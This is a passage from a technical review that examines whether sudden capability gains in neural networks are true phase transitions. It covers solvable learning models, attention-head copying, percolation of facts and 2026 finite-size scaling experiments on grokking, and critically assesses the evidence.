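Gu and colleagues explain the threshold by competition for limited capacity. Let M be the model's capacity in bits, *r* the share of biographies and *p* the frequency of each fact within them. Suppose the loss on web text exceeds its minimum by AM^(−α), where A and α are constants. One more bit of capacity lowers the total loss by *rp* if it stores biographical facts, or by (1 − r)AαM^(−α−1) if it is used for web text. The best possible model stores no biographies until the first reduction is larger than the second. For small shares, the critical value of *r* therefore falls as 1/M^(α+1). In a separate experiment on how often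 a fact must appear before a model learns it, the measured exponent was 1.15, fairly close to the predicted 1.28.

The theory also implies a width for the transition. Let H be the number of bits needed to store all the biographies. At small shares, *r* must increase by a factor of about (1 − H/M)^(−(α+1)) for the model to go from storing none of the biographies to storing all of them. With the predicted exponent, this factor is 2.4 if the biographies would fill half the model and 1.14 if they would fill a tenth.

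If the set of biographies stays fixed while the model grows, the factor approaches 1 and the change becomes a step. If the number of biographies grows in proportion to the model, the width of the change stays constant. Whether the theory predicts a sharp transition therefore depends on how the experimenter takes the limit, so anyone who claims a phase transition in a trained model has to specify what else grows with the model.

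Real text is more varied than these mixtures, and Gu and colleagues expect the threshold to be less visible when a dataset contains many kinds of knowledge, because each kind may have its own threshold.

### Measuring only the width

The transition width needs no infinite limit, and it is what a developer needs to know when deciding how closely to space tests. Because model sizes range over many powers of ten, it makes sense to measure it as a factor. Suppose a score, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, follows a logistic curve in ln N:

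s(N) = 1 / (1 + (N_c/N)^(1/w))

N_c is the size at which the score reaches one half, and *w* is the spread of the curve. The score rises from 10% to 90% as (N_c/N)^(1/w) falls from 9 to 1/9, which means N grows by a factor of 81^w. That factor is 3 when *w* is 0.25, 9 when it is 0.5 and 81 when it is 1.

The factor depends on which axis is used. If data and parameters grow in proportion, training compute grows roughly as the square of the parameter count, so a 9-fold width in parameters is about an 81-fold width in compute.

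The width is hard to estimate from a few models, as GPT-3's three-digit addition scores show. A logistic curve through the scores at 13 billion parameters (8%) and 175 billion (80%) has a width of about 20-fold, but one through the scores at 6.7 billion (0.9%) and 13 billion has a width of only about 3.6-fold. No single logistic curve that rises from zero to 100% fits all three points.

### Choosing an order parameter

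Accuracy on a benchmark is the obvious order parameter, but it can miss large improvements. In *From Approximation to Emergence*, Zhao (2026) gives the example of a model whose probability for the correct answer rises from 0.01 to 0.45 on every question. Its accuracy may still be zero if some wrong answer remains more probable each time. A continuous score, such as the log probability of the correct answer, would show the improvement.

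Zhao argues that an order parameter is most convincing when it is separate from the metric being explained. A jump in accuracy alone may come from the benchmark, but if a separate measure of the network's internal structure changes too, the network itself is more likely to have changed.

Bi and colleagues go further and rule out both loss and accuracy as order parameters, because neither measures the network's internal geometry. They record the network's activations on examples it did not train on and find the main directions in which these activations vary. Their order parameter is the logarithm of the ratio of the variance along the five strongest directions to the variance along all the others. It rises when a few shared patterns come to dominate the activations.

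Ruling out accuracy as an order parameter seems too strict. Physicists accept a singularity in any bulk quantity, and the density of water both jumps at boiling and serves as the order parameter. But a benchmark score averages over test questions rather than parts of the network, so adding questions makes the score more precise without making the network larger. In a magnet with independent arrows, the variance of the magnetization falls as 1/N, so physicists know what to expect when there is no transition. Nobody has a comparable rule for how the variance of a benchmark score across seeds should change with model size.

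Internal measures have a drawback too. There are so many that a researcher who tries enough of them will probably find one that jumps. Even the measure that Bi and colleagues use depends somewhat on the cutoff. Using three directions instead of five gives the same result, but using ten weakens the separation. Choosing the measure in advance would help, and so would interventions. If removing an internal structure removes the ability, and restoring it brings the ability back, the structure is probably not just a by-product.

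### Networks out of equilibrium

Most of the tests in the previous section come from the physics of equilibrium, where energy and temperature alone determine the probability of each arrangement. Trained networks generally do not follow this rule. The usual training method, stochastic gradient descent, repeatedly adjusts the parameters to lower the loss on a small random batch of data. The choice of batch adds noise, which physicists often compare to heat, but Huang and Deng point out that this noise differs between directions and changes with the parameters and the data, so training need not lead to equilibrium.

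At equilibrium, a system moves from arrangement A to arrangement B as often as from B to A, a property called detailed balance. The rule for flipping arrows in the Ising magnet has this property. *Revisiting the Characteristics of Stochastic Gradient Noise and Dynamics* (2021) shows that stochastic gradient descent generally lacks it, and that any steady state it reaches differs from the equilibrium distribution. According to *Stochastic gradient descent performs variational inference* (2017), the parameters of a deep network can keep circulating after their overall distribution has stopped changing. *Noise Balance and Stationary Distribution of Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2023) adds that training does not reach all solutions with the same loss equally often, whereas arrangements with the same energy are equally likely at equilibrium.

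A set of runs with different seeds is therefore more like a batch of glass samples cooled quickly from different starting states than a thermal ensemble. In an equilibrium magnet, the variance of the magnetization also gives its response to a small change in the field. The variance between seeds isn't guaranteed to give such a response, so Bi and colleagues call theirs an operational measure, not a literal thermodynamic response.

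This objection rules out some borrowed formulas but not sharp transitions. Many systems have sharp thresholds without a temperature or energy. In a random graph, for example, each pair of *n* points has a link with probability c/n, so each point has about *c* links on average. If *c* is below 1, the share of points in the largest connected cluster shrinks to zero as *n* grows. If *c* is above 1, that share approaches a fixed positive value S, which satisfies S = 1 − exp(−cS). S is about 58% when *c* is 1.5 and 80% when *c* is 2. The change becomes sharp only as *n* goes to infinity, and the range of *c* over which it happens shrinks as n^(−1/3).

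Percolation is similar. If each link in an infinite square grid is open with some probability, an infinite connected cluster appears once that probability passes one half. Satisfiability problems, which ask whether any assignment of true and false values meets a list of logical conditions, also have a threshold. When the conditions are random and each involves three variables, almost all large problems have a solution below about 4.27 conditions per variable, and almost none do above it.

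Each of these systems has a size, a control parameter and an order parameter, and the ensemble is a collection of independent random draws. Training runs with different seeds fit that description well. Without assuming equilibrium, experimenters can check whether a change narrows with size, whether fluctuations grow and whether curves for different sizes cross, but they can't assume that the exponents will match those of a known magnet or that variance across seeds measures a response.

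The system's definition also includes the training procedure and its stopping rule, because longer training can move a threshold, as it does in grokking. Anyone who increases the size therefore has to specify how the length of training changes with it.

Physicists also study transitions that occur only away from equilibrium. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* describes a proposal by Miller, Zhang and Ganguli that training resembles such a transition. In their proposal, the order parameter is the share of weights still changing, and the system approaches a frozen state in which updates stop.

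Percolation may be a useful model of how an ability appears. In one model that Zhao describes, the points are regularities in the training data, and the links join regularities that work together. The ability appears when enough of the regularities a task needs form one large connected cluster. The natural measure of size in this model is the number of regularities, which need not be proportional to the number of parameters.

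### Emergence without a jump

Krakauer and colleagues object to the borrowed vocabulary for a more basic reason. They argue that a system's behaviour is emergent only if a new, simpler description can predict it without the microscopic details. For example, an engineer can predict how a fluid flows from bulk properties such as its pressure and mass, without following every molecule. An abrupt change is neither necessary nor sufficient for emergence in this sense. A computer program may start working only when someone adds the last loop, but that does not make its behaviour emergent.

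Krakauer and colleagues also see a basic difference between a magnet, whose order arises from simple interactions between nearly identical parts, and a language model. Training adjusts each of the model's parameters individually to fit an enormous amount of human text, so much of the structure in the model's behaviour was already in the text. They conclude that test scores alone cannot show that a model has entered a new phase, and that researchers need to look inside it. One result they find persuasive is unpublished work by Guth and Ménard, who report that the statistical pattern of an image-processing network's weights changes in kind at the same point as a peak in the network's loss.

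*Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* argues that neural networks show genuine emergence like that in physics, chemistry and biology, partly because they are so sensitive to small changes. It cites an experiment in which changing one initial weight by about 10^(−10) had as much effect as choosing all the weights again at random. This is good evidence of chaos, but chaos, like that in weather, does not require a phase transition.

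Krakauer and colleagues seem right that emergence and abruptness are separate questions. Above its critical pressure, water goes from dense to thin without a phase transition, and the equations of fluid flow describe it throughout. An ability could likewise depend on a compact new mechanism inside the network and still develop through a crossover. Their objection that "scale" is not a single quantity is easier to address, because an experimenter can vary one thing, such as the share of biographies, and keep the rest of the procedure fixed.

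## Solvable models of learning that have true transitions

Neural networks can have phase transitions in the physicist's strict sense. In 1990, physicists showed that a very simple network jumps from poor to perfect performance at a definite amount of training data, and that the jump becomes a discontinuity as the network's size goes to infinity. Theorists have since found transitions in more complicated networks, including an attention head like those in language models. In nearly all these cases, the control parameter is the amount of data rather than the number of parameters.

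### A perceptron with weights of +1 or −1

A perceptron multiplies each of *n* input numbers by a weight, adds up the results and outputs the sign of the sum. In the standard problem, a "teacher" perceptron has weights that the learner does not know. The learner sees the teacher's answers to *m* random inputs and must find weights for a "student" perceptron that will answer new inputs the same way. In the binary version, every weight is either +1 or −1, so there are 2^n possible students.

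The control parameter is α = m/n, the number of examples per weight, and the system size is *n*. The order parameter is the overlap R, the average product of matching student and teacher weights, which is 0 for a random student and 1 for a perfect one. *Phase Transitions of Neural Networks* explains that the student's error on new inputs depends only on the angle between the two sets of weights. It equals arccos(R)/π, which is 50% at R = 0 and about 25% at R = 0.7.

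In the limit of large *n*, the lowest error that any learner could achieve falls gradually as α grows, then drops straight to zero when α passes about 1.25. Györgyi derived this result, as did Sompolinsky, Tishby and Seung in *Learning from examples in large neural networks* (1990).

A rough count shows why there is a jump. The number of students with overlap R is about exp(n s(R)), where

s(R) = −((1+R)/2) ln((1+R)/2) − ((1−R)/2) ln((1−R)/2).

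Such a student gives the right answer to one random example with probability 1 − arccos(R)/π. The expected number that fit all αn examples is therefore about exp(n g(R)), with

g(R) = s(R) + α ln(1 − arccos(R)/π).

Here −g acts as a free energy per weight. The term s(R) is larger for mediocre students, because there are more of them, and the other term is larger for accurate ones. For the perfect student, g is exactly 0. With little data, g has a positive peak at a moderate overlap, so exponentially many wrong students fit the examples. More data lowers this peak, which reaches zero at α ≈ 1.45 and R ≈ 0.7. At larger α, only the perfect student is likely to fit.

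The best overlap jumps from about 0.7 to 1 because students that nearly match the teacher fit the examples surprisingly badly. If a perceptron has 10,000 weights, changing one of them changes its answer to 0.64% of inputs, which is about 80 mistakes on 12,500 examples. Too few students are this close to the teacher to make up for the poor fit, so a barrier separates the two minima of the free energy, and the transition is first-order.

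The rough count puts the threshold too high, because a few unusual sets of examples fit a huge number of students and raise the average. The physicists instead averaged the logarithm of the count, using a technique called the replica method, and got 1.249. This method was not rigorous, so mathematicians looked for proofs. *The Transition to Perfect Generalization in Perceptrons* (Baum and Lyuu) showed that 2.0821 examples per weight are enough. *Tight Bounds on Transition to Perfect Generalization in Perceptrons* (Lyuu and Rivin) lowered this to 1.448, the point at which the rough count reaches zero. *Optimal Errors and Phase Transitions in High-Dimensional Generalized Linear Models* (Barbier, Krzakala and colleagues, 2017) proved the replica formula, which confirmed the jump at 1.249.

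### Why a learner can miss the better state

The threshold of 1.249 applies to a learner with unlimited computing time, which could check all 2^n students. Barbier and colleagues compared this learner with a fast algorithm called approximate message passing, which keeps an estimate of each weight and repeatedly updates all the estimates. In the limit of large *n*, they could calculate the overlap after every update. The overlap rises from near zero and stops at the first stationary point of the free energy that it reaches.

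Between 1.249 and 1.493 examples per weight, the algorithm stops in the poor state, although the perfect state has lower free energy. At 1.493, the spinodal, the poor state stops being a local minimum, and the algorithm reaches the perfect one. The algorithm therefore needs about 20% more data than an ideal learner. Barbier and colleagues knew of no efficient algorithm that needs less, and they tended to think none exists.

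Algorithms that change weights at random, much as simulations of magnets flip arrows, may need even more data. Barbier and colleagues cite an older argument that metastable states exist up to at least 1.628, along with speculation from the same work that such algorithms would stay trapped up to that point. Running them for longer would hardly help a large network, because the barrier grows in proportion to *n* and the time to cross it grows exponentially, as in mean-field theories of magnets.

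The gap is wider for a perceptron that outputs +1 if the absolute value of its sum exceeds a cutoff and −1 otherwise. When the cutoff makes both answers equally common, an ideal learner goes from guessing to perfection at exactly one example per weight. No learner could need fewer examples, because each answer provides at most one bit of information and each weight contains one bit. Message passing does no better than guessing up to 1.36 examples per weight and reaches perfection only above 1.566. When Barbier and colleagues trained an ordinary network with two hidden layers on this task, it learned the rule only approximately, and even that took much more data and many more iterations.

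### Changing the weights or adding hidden units

The simple perceptron has no jump if its weights can take any value. Barbier and colleagues calculated its error with some weights set to zero and the rest drawn from a bell curve. The lowest possible error fell smoothly as data increased, and message passing reached this minimum for every amount of data. There is no jump because a student with continuous weights can approach the teacher in arbitrarily small steps, so the perfect student is not isolated from the others.

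A perceptron that outputs the weighted sum of its inputs, instead of the sum's sign, has a continuous transition. If gradient descent starts from zero weights, it can learn only the directions that the training inputs cover. For random inputs, the average squared error therefore falls in proportion to 1 − α, where α is the number of training examples per weight, and reaches zero at α = 1. Just before that point, some directions are barely covered, and the slowest takes a time proportional to 1/(1 − √α)² to learn. This factor is about 12 at α = 0.5 and 380 at α = 0.9, and it diverges at α = 1. The divergence is an example of critical slowing down, and it occurs under ordinary gradient descent without any assumption of equilibrium.

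Adding a hidden layer can bring back the jump. In a committee machine, several perceptrons see the same input and vote on the answer. Schwarze and Hertz (1993), in *Discontinuous Generalization in Large Committee Machines*, studied the limit of many hidden perceptrons. When the number of examples grows in proportion to the number of weights, the error drops abruptly for both binary and continuous weights. When the number of examples grows only in proportion to the number of inputs, the error levels off above zero. Whether the error jumps therefore depends on what grows along with the network, as with the invented biographies in the previous section.

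A network with two hidden perceptrons can have both continuous and discontinuous learning transitions. According to *Mean-field methods and algorithmic perspectives for high-dimensional machine learning* (2021), when such a network has binary weights, the error of an ideal learner drops abruptly to zero at about 1.54 examples per input. Message passing first has a continuous transition at about 1.58, where the two hidden perceptrons begin to take on different roles, and its error drops abruptly to zero only at about 1.99.

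### A transition in which neurons switch a few at a time

*Grokking as a First Order Phase Transition in Two Layer Networks* (Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel, 2023) analyses networks with one hidden layer in which both layers of weights are trained. In its main example, the target output depends only on *z*, the input's component along a single direction. The target is z − 0.3(z³ − 3z), which has a linear part that is easy to learn and a cubic part that is harder.

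They trained the networks to equilibrium by Langevin dynamics, which is gradient descent with weight decay and added noise. Ordinary training generally does not reach equilibrium, but this method does if it runs long enough. The resulting distribution of networks is also the Bayesian posterior, which gives the probability of each set of weights given the training data and a prior preference for small weights.

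The order parameter Φ is the overlap between one hidden neuron's weights and the teacher's direction. In a suitable limit, the hidden neurons affect one another only through the network's average error. The probability that a neuron has overlap Φ is then proportional to exp(−d S(Φ)), where *d* is the number of inputs. As *d* grows, almost all the probability concentrates at the lowest minima of S.

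To reach this limit, Rubin and colleagues increase the number of inputs, hidden neurons and training examples together. They also adjust the noise and the spread of the output weights so that one combination stays fixed:

u = n²σ_a² / (σ⁴dN)

Here *n* is the number of examples, N the number of hidden neurons, σ² the noise strength and σ_a² the scale of the output weights. When *u* is below about 30.2, the single lowest minimum is at Φ = 0, where neurons do not respond to the teacher's direction. At about 30.2, two minima near Φ = 1 and Φ = −1 become as low as the one at Φ = 0, so the transition is first-order.

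The neurons switch gradually because each one that switches reduces the network's error, which weakens the pull on the rest. Over a range of *u*, the minima therefore stay equally low while the share of neurons near ±1 rises. Rubin and colleagues compare this mixed phase to water vapour being compressed, where droplets form and keep the pressure steady until all the vapour is liquid.

Each neuron jumps, but because of this feedback the network's error only starts to fall at the transition and then declines smoothly, just as ice melts gradually while heat flows into it. A first-order transition inside a network can therefore produce a gradual capability curve.

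To check the theory, Rubin and colleagues trained 200 networks at each of several sizes. The smallest networks had 700 hidden neurons, 150 inputs and 3,000 examples. The networks started to learn the cubic part when the noise strength fell to about 0.18, where *u* is 30.2 for these settings. The change was sharper in larger networks. The theory fitted least well just past the transition, where finite size should matter most. If the hidden neurons could not adapt to the task, learning the cubic part would take about half a million examples.

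The paper's second example is addition modulo a prime number, the kind of task on which researchers first saw grokking. The order parameter in this network is the strength of a single frequency in a neuron's weights. In a calculation for modulus 401, the mixed phase spanned noise strengths from 0.227 down to 0.175, and the error decreased by 30% over that range.

This theory explains how a useful internal feature can appear suddenly as data increases or noise decreases, but its connection to grokking is looser than the title suggests. Grokking is a delay during training, and the theory describes only the final equilibrium. The addition network also trains on the complete table, so there are no unseen examples to generalize to. The next section covers the separate experiments needed to measure how grokking changes with system size.

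In this theory, widening the network moves it away from the transition if nothing else changes. N, the number of hidden neurons, is in the denominator of *u*, so doubling N halves *u*, and it takes about 40% more examples to bring the network back. A different rule for setting the output weights could remove this effect, so it is not a general law about wide networks.

### How an attention head learns to copy

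Most language models are transformers, networks that use attention heads to move information between positions in a text. For each token, a head assigns weights to the other tokens and combines their information using these weights. Pairs of heads can work together to continue a pattern from earlier in the text. If "Ms Okafor" has already appeared and the text reaches "Ms" again, such a pair makes "Okafor" a likely next token.

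This takes two steps. A head in an early layer adds to each token a record of the token before it, so "Okafor" is marked as following "Ms". At the second "Ms", a head in a later layer uses this record to find "Okafor" and raises the probability that it comes next. The later head is called an induction head, and the first step is its copy subcircuit. In language models, induction heads form quite abruptly during training. They are important for in-context learning, the ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt. A later section covers attempts to forecast when they form.

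In *Phase Transitions in Attention*, Lavie, Fischer and colleagues (2026) developed a theory of how a network learns the copy subcircuit. They trained a single attention head on random sequences of L = 25 tokens from a vocabulary of V = 5. The correct output at each position is the previous token, except at the first position, where it is the last token in the sequence. The control parameter is P, the number of training sequences.

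An attention pattern is a table with L rows and L columns, which shows how much weight each position gives to every other. Since no token or position in this task is special, Lavie and colleagues consider combinations of just two patterns:

G = c₁(1/L) + c_G(G*/√L)

In the first pattern, called pooling, every entry is 1/L, so each position gives equal weight to every position in the sequence. In the second, G* has a 1 for the previous position and a 0 everywhere else, so each position copies its predecessor. The coefficients c₁ and c_G are the order parameters.

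Averaging over all possible network weights then gives the posterior probability of each attention pattern, which is proportional to exp(−χL s(c₁, c_G)), where *s* depends on P. The exponent χL s is called the effective action and works like a free energy. One part penalizes strong attention patterns, because the prior favours small weights, and the other rewards patterns that predict the training data.

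Lavie and colleagues reduce both the noise and the prior spread of the weights by a factor χ. They first let the width of the network's internal representation go to infinity, and then make L and χ large. The product χL acts as the system size. In their experiments, χ was 30, so χL was 750. At that size, lowering *s* by 0.01 makes a pattern about 1,800 times as probable. In the limit, only the lowest minimum of *s* has any probability.

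Lavie and colleagues solved two versions of the head, one with softmax attention and one with linear attention. Softmax attention, which ordinary transformers use, takes the exponential of each raw score and divides by the total, so the weights are positive and sum to 1. Linear attention, a simplification common in theoretical work, uses the raw scores directly.

With linear attention, reversing the signs of both c₁ and c_G has no effect on *s*, because the output weights can change sign to compensate. For small c₁, *s* is therefore approximately (r/2)c₁² + (v/4)c₁⁴, with *v* positive. When *r* is positive, the minimum is at zero. More data lowers *r*, and once it becomes negative, the minimum moves smoothly to c₁ = ±√(−r/v). The theory predicts this continuous transition at about 23 training sequences. The head then begins to pool, which gives it the frequency of each token in the sequence.

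Copying develops at about 322 sequences. As P increases further, c_G grows and c₁ shrinks, and the loss falls again. This second change is only a crossover, because the first transition has already broken the symmetry between positive and negative signs. c₁ now pushes c_G in one direction, as a steady external field does to a magnet.

In softmax attention, by contrast, adding the same amount to every raw score doesn't change the weights, so c₁ drops out and only the strength of copying is left. The head pools from the start. To copy, it must give the previous position a higher raw score than the other 24. An advantage of 1 increases that position's weight only from 4% to 10%, while an advantage of 6 increases it to 94%. The prior penalty grows as the square of the advantage, so a weak preference is penalized without improving copying much, while a strong one carries a larger penalty but allows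 almost perfect copying.

As a result, the action has two minima, one with weak copying and one with strong copying. At about 300 training sequences the two are equally low, and the best pattern jumps from one to the other, which is a first-order transition. The crossover in linear attention happens at about the same amount of data, so the location alone is not enough to distinguish the transition from a crossover.

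These thresholds depend on the size of the task. For long sequences, the softmax threshold grows as L ln²L, while the crossover in linear attention scales as L^(3/2)V^(1/2). An experimenter studying the softmax transition at increasing L would have to vary P/(L ln²L), because at any fixed P the head would eventually return to pooling.

### How well trained attention heads followed the theory

Lavie and colleagues tested 14 values of P from 1 to 800, with ten networks at each. They trained the networks with Adam, a standard optimizer, then used Langevin updates to sample the posterior. Results from both stages followed the predictions closely. In the softmax networks, copying jumped at about 300 sequences and the loss dropped sharply. In the linear networks, pooling came first and copying gradually replaced it. The sampled networks deviated from the predicted curves around the crossover, where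 fluctuations are large.

The theory puts the first transition in linear attention at 23 sequences, but Lavie and colleagues place it near 100 in one part of their results and near 20 in another. They tested no networks between 20 and 60 sequences, so the exact point is uncertain.

The two checks are also less independent than they appear. Each sampling run began where Adam had stopped, and if a barrier separates two minima, a sampler that starts in the correct one may stay there. Lavie and colleagues also left out of the Adam results any run whose loss showed that it had ended in a worse local minimum. This is reasonable for testing a theory of the best pattern, but it removes the runs in which training did not match the theory.

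None of the softmax runs got stuck, which is a little surprising because some networks that start out pooling should stay in that state after a first-order transition, as message passing does in the binary perceptron. Perhaps the barrier was low at this size, or Adam's path through the full set of weights went around it. Experiments with larger χL could help distinguish these explanations, because the barrier should grow with that product.

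Lavie and colleagues also varied L and V and found that the loss dropped roughly where their formula predicted, which is good evidence for the predicted location of the transition. A finite-size test would also require measuring how the transition narrows as χL grows.

They conclude that the jump has no precursor, which makes copying "intrinsically unpredictable from observable quantities". This seems too strong. The copying minimum exists before it becomes the lowest, so an experimenter could start a network there and check whether it stays. Their own formula also predicts the threshold from sequence length and vocabulary size. They are right, though, that the slowly growing fluctuations that can precede a continuous transition may give no warning of this one.

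### Percolation in a network of facts

*A Percolation Model of Emergence* (Lubana, Kawaguchi and colleagues, 2024) studies a task closer to ordinary language. The researchers trained small transformers on an artificial language with 900 entities, such as people or objects, and 18,000 properties. The entities and properties are divided into ten separate classes, and an entity can have only properties from its own class. The models had to write sentences, unscramble shuffled ones and build sentences from given words. Every batch contained newly generated text, so the number of training steps also measures the amount of data.

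The models learned grammar first, after about 100 training steps. At around 1,000 steps, they suddenly learned which subjects, verbs and objects belong together. At about 10,000 steps, they began to learn which descriptions fit which entities, and Lubana and colleagues explain this last change in terms of percolation.

Their model is a graph with a point for each entity and each property. A link joins two points if the training text has used them together. If the text has mentioned a man walking, a tall man and a lawyer walking, the links connect "lawyer" to "tall" through "walking" and "man". A learner could therefore infer that a lawyer can be tall without having read about a tall lawyer.

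Let E be the number of entities in a class, K the number of properties and *p* the probability that a given pair has a link. Each property leads to about pE entities, and each of those leads to about pK more properties. A cluster can keep growing only if p²EK is greater than 1, so the threshold is

p_c = 1/√(EK).

A class with 90 entities and 1,800 properties reaches the threshold at about 400 links, or 0.25% of the possible pairs. Above the threshold, the largest cluster's share of the points grows in proportion to p − p_c, so the transition is continuous.

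If the number of entities stays fixed, the number of links at the threshold grows as √K, where K is the number of descriptive properties. The number of training steps needed to reach the threshold should grow at the same rate, so four times as many properties should require twice as many steps. Lubana and colleagues trained models with different values of K. When they divided the training steps by √K, the models began to choose valid descriptions for entities at about the same point.

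The prediction failed for the task of unscrambling sentences that contain these descriptions. The threshold for that task grew as K^1.5, so four times as many properties made it eight times as high. When the team doubled the number of entities, the exponent rose to nearly 2, while the exponent for choosing valid descriptions stayed at 0.5. The team has no explanation for this, but suspects that unscrambling also depends on other mechanisms that the model has to learn.

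Even in the successful case, the theory predicts how the threshold moves but not where it is. The language contains 15% of the possible pairs in each class, about 60 times the critical share. A learner that remembered every pair after seeing it once would cross the threshold after fewer than 2% of the language's pairs, but the models took about 10,000 steps. They probably needed to see each pair many times.

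The size of the rise does suggest that the models inferred new pairs. Lubana and colleagues estimate that memory alone could give at most 15% to 20% accuracy on the descriptions, and the models reached 30% to 35%. However, accuracy rose slowly, roughly with the logarithm of the amount of data. The curves also had nearly the same shape for different values of K, whereas a percolation transition should get sharper as the graph grows. These results, averaged over only three seeds, therefore support the predicted shift in the threshold better than they support a true transition.

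### From these models to capability curves

The solvable models differ in what drives the change and in what goes to infinity:

| Model | What drives the change | What goes to infinity | Kind of change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceptron with binary weights | Examples per weight | Number of weights | First-order |
| Perceptron with continuous weights | Examples per weight | Number of weights | Smooth |
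| Rubin and colleagues' network | Data, noise and width, combined in *u* | Inputs, hidden neurons and examples | First-order, with a mixed phase |
| Softmax attention | Training sequences | χL | First-order |
| Linear attention | Training sequences | χL | Continuous, then a crossover |
| Graph of entities and properties | Share of pairs with a link | Entities and properties | Continuous |

Whether a solvable model has a jump depends on small design choices, such as the choice between binary and continuous weights in the simple perceptron, or between softmax and linear attention on the same copying task. Theorists therefore can't infer from one such model whether large language models in general have first-order transitions. Softmax attention is the closest match to current models, but the theory covers only one head in one layer. Nobody has solved the two-layer version that contains a complete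 induction head.

None of these models predicts a jump from adding parameters alone. In the binary perceptron, adding weights while keeping the number of examples fixed lowers α and moves the student away from learning the teacher's rule perfectly, partly because the teacher has as many weights as the student, so the task gets harder as the network grows. On the GPT-3 curve, by contrast, every model faces the same three-digit addition task. The competition for capacity described by Gu and colleagues, discussed in the previous section, is closer to the GPT-3 case, since a larger model can store facts that a smaller one cannot.

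All the first-order thresholds in the table also describe the most probable state after unlimited training. A real training run may reach that state late or never. Lavie and colleagues trace the difference to the order in which two limits are taken. If training time goes to infinity before the noise goes to zero, the network ends in the best minimum. In the opposite order, it can stay in a worse minimum however long it trains.

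A jump in a real run may therefore mark when the network escapes from a worse state, well after the better one became possible. In the binary perceptron, no algorithm can reliably generalize perfectly below 1.249 examples per weight, but a particular algorithm may need 1.5 or more. Measuring the threshold only by training networks would give an upper limit on the theoretical value, and a better algorithm could produce the jump with less data.

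## Finite-size scaling experiments on grokking and pruning

In 2026, several groups ran finite-size tests on trained networks. Most studied grokking, because a network that learns modular arithmetic is small enough to train thousands of times.

### Modular addition with the modulus as size

The most complete test came from Bi and colleagues in March 2026. They trained a two-layer transformer to add two numbers modulo a prime p. The system size is p, and the control parameter is the fraction f of the addition table's p² entries that the network trains on. To get the order parameter m, they divided the variance of the network's activations along their five strongest directions by the variance along all the others, then took the logarithm. They averaged m over roughly the last 1,000 training steps, so their results describe the network's final state, not the delay before it groks.

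The first sweep covered 13 primes from 53 to 251 and ten fractions from 0.15 to 0.80. With 50 seeds for each combination, that came to 6,500 runs. The rise of m with f got steeper as p increased. Bi and colleagues then calculated a version of the Binder cumulant,

U = 1 − ⟨m⁴⟩/(3⟨m²⟩²),

where the angle brackets now mean an average over seeds. The curves of U for different primes crossed near f = 0.390, and the crossings did not drift significantly with p.

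Next they checked whether the peak variance of m between seeds keeps growing with p, as at a transition, or levels off, as at a crossover. They fitted the peaks with a power law and with the curve A(1 − exp(−bp)), which levels off at A. They compared the fits using the Akaike information criterion, which penalizes both poor fit and extra parameters. The power law scored 11.4 points better, and researchers usually treat a difference of more than 10 as strong evidence.

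A second sweep focused on the region around the crossing, with six primes from 149 to 397, eleven fractions from 0.36 to 0.46, and again 50 seeds each. The curves crossed near 0.418, the spread of the crossings fell from 0.057 to 0.019, and the power law's lead grew to 16.8. Both formulas have two free parameters, so the lead depends only on how closely they fit. If each prime contributes one peak, the other formula's squared error was about 2.4 times the power law's in the first sweep and 16 times in the second.

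The evidence on whether the transition is first-order or continuous was mixed. At a first-order transition, the lowest value of U should become negative as the system grows. Extrapolating the first sweep to infinite p gave a minimum of 0.001 ± 0.157, which suggests a continuous transition, but the second gave −0.67 ± 0.11, which suggests a first-order one. A first-order transition should also produce two peaks in a histogram of m over seeds, but Bi and colleagues found only one peak at every setting they checked. They concluded that grokking in this network behaves like a transition rather than a smooth crossover, but left its order open.

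### How secure that conclusion is

The sharpening with p is probably real, since it appears in the raw curves without any fitting. It is harder to rule out a crossover, partly because Bi and colleagues tried only one formula for it, A(1 − exp(−bp)), which rises fastest at the start and then steadily flattens. If the peaks grew slowly at first, then quickly, and levelled off only at p = 1,000, that would be a crossover, but this formula would fit it badly over the primes they tested. The largest prime is also only 7.5 times the smallest, and a crossover can keep sharpening until the system outgrows its correlation length. Bi and colleagues acknowledge that they tested a simple alternative and not every possible crossover.

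Bi and colleagues also define susceptibility differently from physicists, who multiply the variance of the order parameter by the size of the system. Bi and colleagues multiply it by the number of seeds, which is always 50, so their susceptibility grows only if the variance does. In the Ising magnet at the critical temperature, the variance shrinks slowly as the system gets larger, and the susceptibility grows only because of the factor of size. The quantity m has no upper limit, and its curves shift upward at larger primes, so the variance could grow just because the low and high values of m move further apart. Dividing each curve by its total rise would show whether this is the reason.

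The crossing point is uncertain too. It moved by 0.028 between the sweeps, more than the second sweep's standard deviation of 0.019. An earlier analysis of the first sweep gave 0.411, and the value of 0.390 comes from keeping only the main group of crossings. The first sweep has no fractions between 0.35 and 0.40 or between 0.40 and 0.50, so interpolation could account for differences of this size. The narrow spread in the second sweep is also limited evidence of a common crossing point, because crossings scattered evenly over a window 0.10 wide would have a standard deviation of 0.029, not far above 0.019.

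Comparing multiplication with addition gives a rough estimate of the error. Apart from the entries that involve zero, a multiplication table modulo p is an addition table modulo p − 1 with the numbers relabelled. The two should therefore be about equally hard for a network that treats numbers as arbitrary symbols. In the original analysis, multiplication crossed at 0.431 and addition at 0.411, so an error of about 0.02 seems likely.

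A deeper problem is that U depends on where m equals zero. In a magnet, the symmetry between up and down fixes the zero of the magnetization. Here m is zero when the five strongest directions carry exactly half of the variance, which has no special meaning. If m has a bell-shaped distribution with mean μ and standard deviation s, then

U = (2/3)(μ²/(μ² + s²))².

The curves for two primes therefore cross where μ/s is the same for both. Adding a constant to m has no effect on the networks, but it changes that ratio and can move the crossing. Bi and colleagues know that m lacks the magnet's symmetry and rely only on the crossing, not the height of U. But a crossing is meaningful only if m as a whole follows the finite-size scaling formula, and their attempts to show this by data collapse were unstable, with estimates of the exponent 1/ν ranging from 0.5 to 3.0.

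The negative minimum has the same weakness. An exponential distribution, which has a single peak, gives U = −1, but adding the original mean to every value changes U to +0.13. A single unusual run can also make U negative. If 49 of 50 seeds have m = 1 and the last has m = 5, U is about −1. So a minimum of −0.67 is weak evidence of two phases, especially when the histograms have one peak. The histograms don't exclude two phases either, because one of the two checks requires a balanced number of seeds on each side of a gap and would miss a case in which only a few runs had switched.

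Two features of the training could make the results vary with p. All 50 seeds at a given p and f share one random choice of training examples, so adding seeds would not average out the effect of an unusually helpful choice. Training is also capped at 40,000 steps for every prime. At f = 0.4, this allows about 18,000 passes through the training data when p is 53, but only about 325 when p is 397. Networks take longer to grok when they have less data, so a fixed cap could raise the apparent threshold at large primes, and the crossing did move up as p increased.

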